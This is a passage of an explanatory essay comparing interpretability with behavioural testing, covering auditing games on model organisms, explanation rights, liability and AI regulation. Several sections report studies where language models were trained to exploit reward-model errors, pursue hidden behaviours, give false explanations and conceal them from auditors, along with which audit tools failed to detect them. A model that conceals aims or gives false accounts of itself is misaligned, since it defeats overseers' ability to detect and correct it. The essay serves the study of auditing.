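COMPAS also illustrates the danger of an unfaithful explanation. ProPublica approximated its scores with a simpler formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS treated black defendants differently even after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin replies that race could have compensated for the formula's crude treatment of age. COMPAS might therefore not use race directly, although its scores could still differ between racial groups because of other factors correlated with race.

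Like the pneumonia models, her example uses facts that already mean something to people, such as age and past offences. For such data, developers should at least try a readable model before accepting an opaque one. It's much less clear how to build a readable model for a chatbot, whose inputs are words in endless combinations.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models on computer code and forced nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a given task, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for that task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the text.

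The circuits that supporters of full understanding cite as progress, with half a dozen or so channels and neurons, were on average about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The researchers also used a fairly strict test. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over all the training text. Averages over only the task's examples could have supplied some of the answer.

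The sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser at a given size also made the models less capable. Larger sparse models improved the trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Neurons outside the chosen circuits were generally harder to interpret. The work therefore explains selected behaviours much better than before, but it does not fully explain even a small model.

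David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a different route in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want developers to prove that an AI system meets a safety requirement, using three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks whether the system meets the specification in that world model and produces a proof that others can inspect.

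For software that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require the daily chance of dangerously low blood sugar to stay below one in a million. The verifier would try to prove that the software's doses meet that limit. This might not require explaining the AI system that chose the doses, since the verifier could check each dose before the pump delivered it. People would instead need to understand the world model and the specification.

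Critics object that the world is too hard to specify. A proof about the pump doesn't cover a patient who takes an unlisted drug or a tube that comes loose, unless the world model includes them. For a general-purpose assistant, the world model would have to predict how people respond to advice, and the specification would have to define harm across almost every part of life. Supporters accept that world models will be imperfect and uncertain, and they allow guarantees to be stated as probabilities. The proposal is therefore most plausible for narrow tasks in settings that engineers already understand well.

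## Studies that compare the two approaches on the same models

No developer can yet prove that a chatbot has no hidden aims, but researchers can measure how well different methods find aims they have planted in a model. They train the model to behave in some unusual way and to conceal it, then count how often investigators who haven't been told what the behaviour is find it with each set of tools. Researchers call the trained model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

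The design allows a direct comparison between behavioural testing and interpretability because all the investigators work on the same models and the organisers know the right answers. The organisers can judge a white-box tool by how much better investigators do with it than without it.

### Four teams and one hidden aim

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an experiment involving reward models, which are AI models that score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models really make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model then exploited the other five as well. Only the supposed errors connected the 52 behaviours,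 so the researchers were confident that the model was aiming for high scores and had not just learned 47 separate habits. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and one had no training data. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the odd behaviours and asked it to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the team without the training data failed.

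The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the errors. They could then read the full list there or ask the model for it. Ordinary questioning also produced clues. The model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors wrote the start of its answer, using a line about what it should remember not to mention, it sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

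The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, and one researcher found the crucial data in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents about reward models. Anthropic at first took this as a sign that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was hiding, but then found that a search engine for the training data found the documents equally well when given the same sentence.

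The autoencoder did better in a follow-up test that started from a chocolate omelette recipe. A search for similar text returned only more recipes, but some of the autoencoder features active while the model wrote the recipe were related to errors in reward models. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and one model, and says the work doesn't establish whether interpretability helps audits in practice. The game does show that the teams' results relied heavily on access to the training data. That is a problem for real audits, where a harmful aim may not come from a few documents that auditors can find.

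### Auditing without the training data

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues played the same game with natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, and an AI investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no information about the original experiment. The investigator won if it discovered that the model under investigation knew its odd behaviours exploited errors in reward models.

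Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator won 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations that referred to the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders, which the researchers had trained only on general text, didn't help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected those habits.

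This is the best result so far for a white-box tool in a game where questioning alone nearly always failed, but the investigator still lost at least 85% of the time. The researchers also had help that a real auditor would lack, because they applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model errors in this kind of model. When they tried a later layer, the descriptions included individual habits but not reward models.

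The advantage also disappeared when the investigator could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents. It often searched for "reward model" and found them almost immediately. It did worse when it also had the later training data, because it expected to find the cause there and spent most of its time searching that data.

### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A result for one model may not hold for others. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a particular country.

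The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They taught the model the behaviour using either sample conversations in which an assistant behaved that way or 40,000 made-up documents describing it. They then taught the model to conceal the behaviour, using either examples of successful concealment alone or both those and examples of confessions to avoid.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation and change that model's standing instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if at least one was right. There were 16 runs for each model and set-up, more than 11,000 in total.

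With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three most successful tools were all black-box:

- Text completion makes the model continue a piece of raw text that has none of the usual formatting of a conversation. It raised success to 58.0%.
- User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Success was 53.2%.
- Prefilling makes the model continue an answer that someone else has begun. Success was 51.6%.

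These figures come from versions of the three tools in which another AI model wrote many different inputs and returned all the results. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the tools did no better than chat. The tools don't require access to weights or activations, but they require control over the exact text that reaches the model, which someone using an ordinary chat window may not have.

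The researchers also tried five white-box tools. One was a sparse autoencoder and another was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The logit lens converts activations from partway through the model into the words they would predict. The remaining two tools added patterns to the activations to make the model more honest or more likely to confess. On average, these tools helped with only one of the four kinds of model:

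| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Effect of white-box tools on success |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of concealment | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Examples of concealment | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Examples of concealment and confession | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Examples of concealment and confession | Down 3.8 points |

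The average in the top row combines tools with very different results. The investigator did about 11 points worse with the honesty pattern than with chat alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. But text completion reached 86.6% on the same models. The researchers had also used 6 of these 14 models while developing their tools, so the tools may do worse on unfamiliar models.

For the models in the bottom row, success averaged 22.2% across all the set-ups, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which row's models are most like a future model that conceals an aim it developed by accident, so choosing auditing tools from the results in the top row alone would be risky.

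### When a good clue doesn't help

Some tools found relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. In one set of models, the hidden behaviour was to write code that passed particular tests without solving the general problem. The sparse autoencoder picked up features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. This was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The connection is easier to see for someone who already knows the hidden behaviour.

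Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give two other reasons for it. The investigator often neglected a useful tool, the simple version of text completion, which it never used in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools could also distract the investigator. The pattern meant to make models more honest often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

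Petri, a black-box tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour, caused a similar problem. It gave the investigator 50 summaries of its conversations with each model. Investigators who read them asked the model about a third as many questions as those who had only chat. They found some behaviours more often but missed others that chat usually revealed, and their overall success fell to 30.9%.

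When the investigator followed a clue, the improvement could be large. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, whose features led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 each with text completion and prefilling. None of the white-box tools helped with models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. User sampling revealed this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

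The figures therefore measure how well each tool works for a particular investigator. A more capable investigator might make better use of both the features and the chat, so it's hard to predict which tool's results would improve more.

### Separating what a model tells people from what its internals reveal

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate cases where a white-box tool reveals something that questioning the model couldn't from cases where it only saves effort. A tool may seem useful only because the investigator didn't ask the right question. If the model would have explained its behaviour when asked, the investigator could have learned the same thing without the tool.

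They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. A model might receive ten facts about a car and say whether to buy it. The rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the facts, for example "buy if the car is red and has more than 200 horsepower". The models were of three kinds:

- Some learned to explain the true rule after each decision.
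- Some learned to give a false explanation, based only on facts that the rule didn't use.
- The rest learned to give decisions with no explanation.

An AI investigator saw ten of a trained model's decisions, sometimes with extra information about the same ten cases. It wrote down the rule it thought the trained model was using, and another AI model applied that rule to 90 new cases. The score was the percentage of new cases in which applying the rule gave the same answer as the trained model.

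The researchers also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on that case. If A is the highest accuracy that any investigator could achieve with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If the explanation and the examples already give away the rule, I is zero and the tool can't improve the best possible score. The left side says that a tool can't hurt an ideal investigator, who could always ignore it. Real investigators aren't ideal, as the false confessions in AuditBench showed.

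The experiment gave these average scores:

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

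Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box method. When they gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, while the other white-box methods made little difference.

Gradient-based methods work like the simplest saliency maps, but they score facts in the input instead of pixels. Relevance patching is a more elaborate version, and both give high scores to facts that influence the decision. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. For the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods they analysed, the figure was about 2% or less. A model may represent a car's colour whether or not colour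 affects its decision, so detecting "red" in the model reveals little about the rule.

Relevance patching helped the investigator identify the right facts more than its overall score suggests. For the models that gave no explanation, the investigator scored 78.4% with relevance patching and 61.6% with the ten decisions alone, on a measure that combines the share of relevant facts it named with the share of named facts that were relevant. But the investigator also had to work out the cut-off for each number, such as 200 horsepower, and relevance patching helped less with that.

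A simple program that didn't look inside the models did about as well as the simple gradients. It took decision trees that fitted the ten examples and decided each new case by majority vote among them. It scored 77.1% for models with no explanation and 78.5% for models with a false one. The program had an advantage because it was written for a rule known to be a decision tree. An auditor of a chatbot wouldn't know the form of the rule or have a list of ten facts to choose from, so neither method would transfer easily.

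### Behaviours that nobody planted

All these games use behaviours that researchers deliberately put into a model. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random number in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a piece of code. When the researchers renamed two of the code's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, because the model had relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

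The researchers built a prediction test from thousands of experiments like this. An AI investigator read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the change would make a large difference to the behaviour. It worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

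None of the tools improved the investigator's predictions for either of the two models in the main test. The researchers got the same result with investigator models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and after another AI model had spent a night trying to find better ways to use each tool. A weak investigator is therefore a less convincing explanation for the negative result than it was in AuditBench. Karvonen and his three co-authors had all helped develop the activation oracle, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

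The researchers suggest that planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they leave something unexpected to find. For example, if a model is trained to keep a word secret, that word may show up in its activations even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. In the example with the code, the cause was visible in the prompt. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had a real effect.

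The researchers couldn't let the investigator alter the model's activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. This ruled out the kind of intervention that had shown why the other model put chocolate in omelettes. In practice, anyone who can change the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Developers most need tools for questions they can't answer this way, such as whether unspoken awareness of a test caused a model to behave well. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for those questions, but they didn't test them directly.

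### How the training affects the result

The way researchers plant a behaviour can also damage the model in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of Pando's models and found that they had become noticeably worse at ordinary conversation and that their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original Gemma model's. The researchers retrained copies with the same rules using a gentler method, in which the models learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that regained the most general ability.

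The correlation that Wang and colleagues found makes Pando's negative results less certain for tools that depend on a healthy model. They didn't establish what caused it, so it doesn't show that gentler training would reverse those results.

They also planted three medical biases in Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young people more aggressively, and giving lower doses to Asian patients. An AI auditor then investigated 163 versions. All three white-box tools the researchers tried helped the auditor find the racial bias, but a pattern meant to make the model more honest made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Black-box auditing worked best when the model's written reasoning explicitly used the patient's race, sex or age.

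A tool's usefulness therefore depends on the behaviour as well as the training. Whether white-box tools do better on average could depend on which biases are tested.

### Finding a fault and clearing a model

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the investigator always made ten guesses. The success rate therefore measures how often one of the guesses was right, but not how often an investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs both figures.

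Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an investigator who never raises false alarms examines it and finds nothing. If the investigator finds 58% of hidden behaviours, as with the best tool in AuditBench, the chance that the model has one falls to about 4.5%. If the investigator finds only 22.2%, the average for the hardest models, the chance falls to 8%. The 4.5% and 8% figures may be too low, because a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one nobody intended.

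Repeating an audit would add little if it missed the same behaviours each time. A different method may add more, as text completion did for the model that opposed AI regulation.

Researchers could measure false alarms by including models with no planted quirks and penalising wrong guesses. Scoring would still be difficult, because ordinary models have faults too. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so some guesses that counted as wrong may have described real problems.

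## Reasons for understanding other than preventing failures

Auditors look for hidden behaviours because they don't know how reliable a model is. If they did know, most arguments for understanding the model would lose their force, because in those arguments understanding is a means to safety. But if a bank had measured its lending model's error rate exactly and considered it low enough, the people the model turned down could still ask for reasons, and someone would still have to answer for its remaining errors. The model might also have learned something about borrowers that the bank's staff would like to know.

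### What an error rate can't tell a refused applicant

Suppose the model refuses 2,000 applicants. To check it, the bank once lent to a random sample of people the model would have refused, and one in ten repaid. The bank therefore knows that about 200 of the 2,000 refusals are mistakes, but it doesn't know which. Nadia is refused, and the bank tells her that 90% of its refusals are right.

Nadia's credit file might contain a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, in which case she should dispute it. The model might have marked her down for moving house often, which she did because she worked on short hospital contracts. If so, she should challenge that rule. Or she might owe too much and qualify once she has paid off £2,000, in which case she should start saving. The 90% figure is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't help her decide what to do.

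In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a moral right to explanations on people's strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules that govern them, plan around those rules, and get mistakes corrected. She limits the right to institutions that hold power over people who can't reasonably avoid them, such as courts and welfare offices. An explanation must also protect this interest better than the alternatives do, and impose only burdens that everyone could reasonably accept.

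Giving people evidence that something may have gone wrong is easier than explaining a decision to them, but it may not be enough for them to challenge the decision. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer and wouldn't have known what the score meant. To challenge it, they would need to know why the employers thought the test was relevant to the job.

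### When a statement of the rules is enough

An explanation of this kind need not describe a model's internals. Vredenburgh discusses an Australian government program that looked for benefit overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. A woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the program could wrongly flag her for claiming too much while out of work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong without knowing how the code produced each one.

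Vredenburgh asks institutions to provide the main rules and the reasons for them, along with free advisers who can help people use this information. For some purposes, she also wants institutions to explain what generally causes outcomes such as repaying a loan, so that people know what to change.

A neural network may not follow any short list of rules. A bank could train a simpler model to imitate the network and take the rules from that model. But if the simpler model gives the real reason for 95% of the 2,000 refusals, the other 100 people get a false one. If Nadia were one of them, she would be better off with no explanation, because she might spend a year paying off a credit card that wasn't the reason for her refusal and then be refused again.

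Vredenburgh accepts that simplified rules can mislead people. She thinks the right to explanation sometimes rules out opaque systems when a decision imposes serious harm or withholds something people are entitled to. She allows rougher explanations when an institution distributes benefits, as long as applicants are equally well placed to compete for them.

The bank could avoid the false explanations by running Nadia's application again with one fact changed. If the model approves her when her debt falls from £9,000 to £7,000, the bank can truthfully tell her so, whatever happens inside the model. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar approach in a case where a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that giving the customer a complicated formula would not be enough, but that explaining how far different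 personal data would have changed the result might be.

This black-box test of one person's case also has limits. Many changes might reverse the decision, and the bank chooses which to report. The test might show that Nadia would have got the loan if she had moved less often, but it can't show why the bank considers it fair to count her moves against her. Research on the network couldn't show that either, because the network doesn't contain the bank's reasons.

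Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no such right, because an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or worse than some alternative at getting people what they want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in other areas of policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare to support a general right.

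Nadia's case partly supports the objection. If the bank let her read her file and had an employee reconsider her application, she could get the false debt removed without an explanation of the model. But a file can contain hundreds of entries, and she might not notice the one that affected the decision. The objection is strongest where people can easily see their data and appeal, and weakest where appeals exist but few people use them.

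### Who answers for the mistakes

UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The news organisation STAT found that managers set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's predictions. Senate investigators found that the company's rate of refusing such care more than doubled after it introduced the program.

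The law professor Ignacio Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026), reports two further figures from a lawsuit: about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't show that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong. But it was a clear reason to investigate, and UnitedHealth could have disclosed both figures without revealing any code. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the company to hand over internal policies, training materials and other documents.

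Cofone distinguishes three kinds of opaque systems: those that are hard to explain because they are complex, those the public lacks the training to follow, and those a company keeps secret. Interpretability research could help with complexity. Expert advisers can help people who lack the training, and courts and regulators can order companies to disclose their secrets. Much of the opacity people complain about would therefore remain even if interpretability research succeeded.

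In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach treats AI as part of a larger system of people, organisations and technology. He argues that making this system more trustworthy is a more promising way to build trust in AI than trying to make the model itself transparent. People trust airliners in a similar way. Most passengers don't understand jet engines, but they know that regulators inspect them and that investigators will study any crash.

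The comparison also suggests why institutions may not be enough. Passengers can leave jet engines to experts because some experts understand them. If nobody understood an AI system, an investigator might be unable to tell the public why it had failed or whether it could fail the same way again. Von Eschenbach himself calls transparency a necessary condition for trust, although he thinks current methods do little to make deep neural networks clear to most people.

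Seth Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* gives a political reason for wanting more than good results. Lazar argues that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge that use. Opaque computer systems could make this impossible. A city whose model allocated housing well would still have to let residents see and dispute the basis for its decisions.

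Assigning responsibility for harm depends less on understanding, because the law can do it without establishing how the system produced the error. Suppose a reliable hospital model makes an error and a patient dies. Records may show whether a nurse entered the wrong age or ignored a warning. If the staff did everything correctly, the law can still make the manufacturer pay. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability requires courts to presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The family could therefore receive compensation even if nobody learns what went wrong in the network.

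An explanation can also increase trust without being true. *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a new study of whether explanations tailored to people's worldviews do more than technical detail to restore public trust after an AI failure. If they do, tailoring would be as useful to a company with a false explanation as to anyone with a true one.

### Learning something from a model

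Researchers have used a model's internals to teach chess experts something new. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for concepts that strong human players didn't have.

Researchers compared AlphaZero's activations along the line of play it preferred with those along a worse alternative, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones and a weaker version of the network could learn from positions that illustrated it. Four top grandmasters then tried chess puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same patterns. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

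Four players are too few for a firm conclusion, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players also learned by studying the program's moves, so the work on activations was mainly a way to select the lessons. Chess players had already learned from AlphaZero without that work. After DeepMind published some of AlphaZero's games, several leading players began to push their edge pawns forward more often, as AlphaZero did.

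A grandmaster can try a chess model's idea and see whether it wins, but outside chess it may be harder to tell whether a model has learned something true. A doctor, for example, would have been wrong to take the pneumonia models' asthma rule for a medical discovery. A faithful explanation shows what a model has learned, but scientists would still need an experiment to find out whether that is true of patients.

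Another reason to understand models is to learn new ideas from them. This reason doesn't depend on the models being dangerous, and it would become stronger as they became more capable. It also requires less complete understanding than safety does. A biologist who finds one new idea in a model has gained something, even if she can't explain the rest of it.

### What laws and standards require

The *EU AI Act*, adopted in 2024, puts accuracy and explanation in separate articles. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose. Article 13 requires developers to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in certain decisions and the main elements of those decisions.

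Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of one of the high-risk systems that the Act lists, with some exceptions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Nadia's bank might tell her that the model gave her a score of 540, that it normally lends only above 600, that her existing debt lowered the score most, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. This explanation would probably cover the main elements, and the bank could give it without knowing how the network combined the facts.

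In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed part of the Act. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 13 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices.

The amended timetable doesn't postpone *Article 86*, which was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it does postpone the rule that determines which systems count as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027. The EU's data protection law already gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some fully automated decisions, and the Court of Justice interpreted this wording in the phone contract case.

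The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar division in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, which lists "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST calls a system explainable if people can get an account of how it works, and interpretable if they can tell what its output means in the setting where they use it.

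The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divided its 2021 guidance on machine learning into four blocks, including explainability and learning assurance, which covers how developers choose the data, train the model and show that it will perform well on new inputs. The 2024 revision groups the explanations that developers and accident investigators need with learning assurance, and puts those that pilots and air traffic controllers need under human factors. A separate block covers safeguards against the risk that remains if engineers can't understand well enough how the model works.

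Test results could satisfy some of these requirements much better than others:

| Requirement | What it asks for | Could test results satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Suitable accuracy, robustness and security | Largely, though security also depends on design |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that lets an organisation interpret the output | Partly, since the instructions must include accuracy figures |
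| AI Act, Article 86 | The main elements of a particular decision | An overall score could not, but rerunning the person's case might help |
| NIST, "safe" | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Partly, together with safeguards and monitoring |
| NIST, "explainable and interpretable" | An account of how the system works and what its output means | Accuracy scores could not |
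| EASA, learning assurance | Well-managed data and training, and good performance on new inputs | Partly, together with records of how developers built the model |
| EASA, explainability | Clear, timely information for the people who use or investigate the system | Only tests of whether people can use the information |

These texts treat explanation as a separate requirement, so a developer can't satisfy it with high accuracy alone. But they mostly require information that a particular person can use, such as a borrower, a pilot or an investigator. None of them requires developers to recover the full mechanism of a neural network, and a developer could meet many of the requirements with good records, simple models or black-box tests. They support treating explanation as a separate duty more clearly than treating mechanistic interpretability as a separate field.

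### American research priorities

The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommends investment in interpretability under a heading that also covers control and robustness, and it covers AI evaluations under another heading. The plan therefore separates understanding from testing, but it doesn't rank interpretability above control or robustness.

The plan's reason for funding the work is mostly reliability. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, the plan says that experts often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that this unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. The plan calls for a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and the think tank IAPS notes that it also recommends including these subjects in the next national plan for AI research.

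DARPA and the National Science Foundation have since set up AI Forge, a programme in which universities work on problems that matter for national security. The programme's guide, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), sets out 15 challenges, five each for interpretability, control and resistance to attack. DARPA argues that companies neglect such problems because they offer no immediate commercial return, but Anthropic funded interpretability research for years without such a return.

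The guide defines interpretability broadly. One of the five challenges is to find, without access to the model's internals, the causes of failures that emerge over many steps. Another is to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research. Only some of the work would therefore involve looking inside a model. The guide also mentions extracting new concepts from models trained on scientific data, but as a secondary use of tools meant mainly for oversight.

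DARPA's request for information described projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round capped each project's budget at $1.5 million, excluding cloud computing, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

For comparison, ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that the Department of Energy awarded an average of about $13 million each to projects that use AI for science. The two programmes have different aims, so the figures don't show that the government undervalues interpretability. The AI Forge figures also don't show how much interpretability will receive, because each university could apply to work on only one of the 15 challenges.
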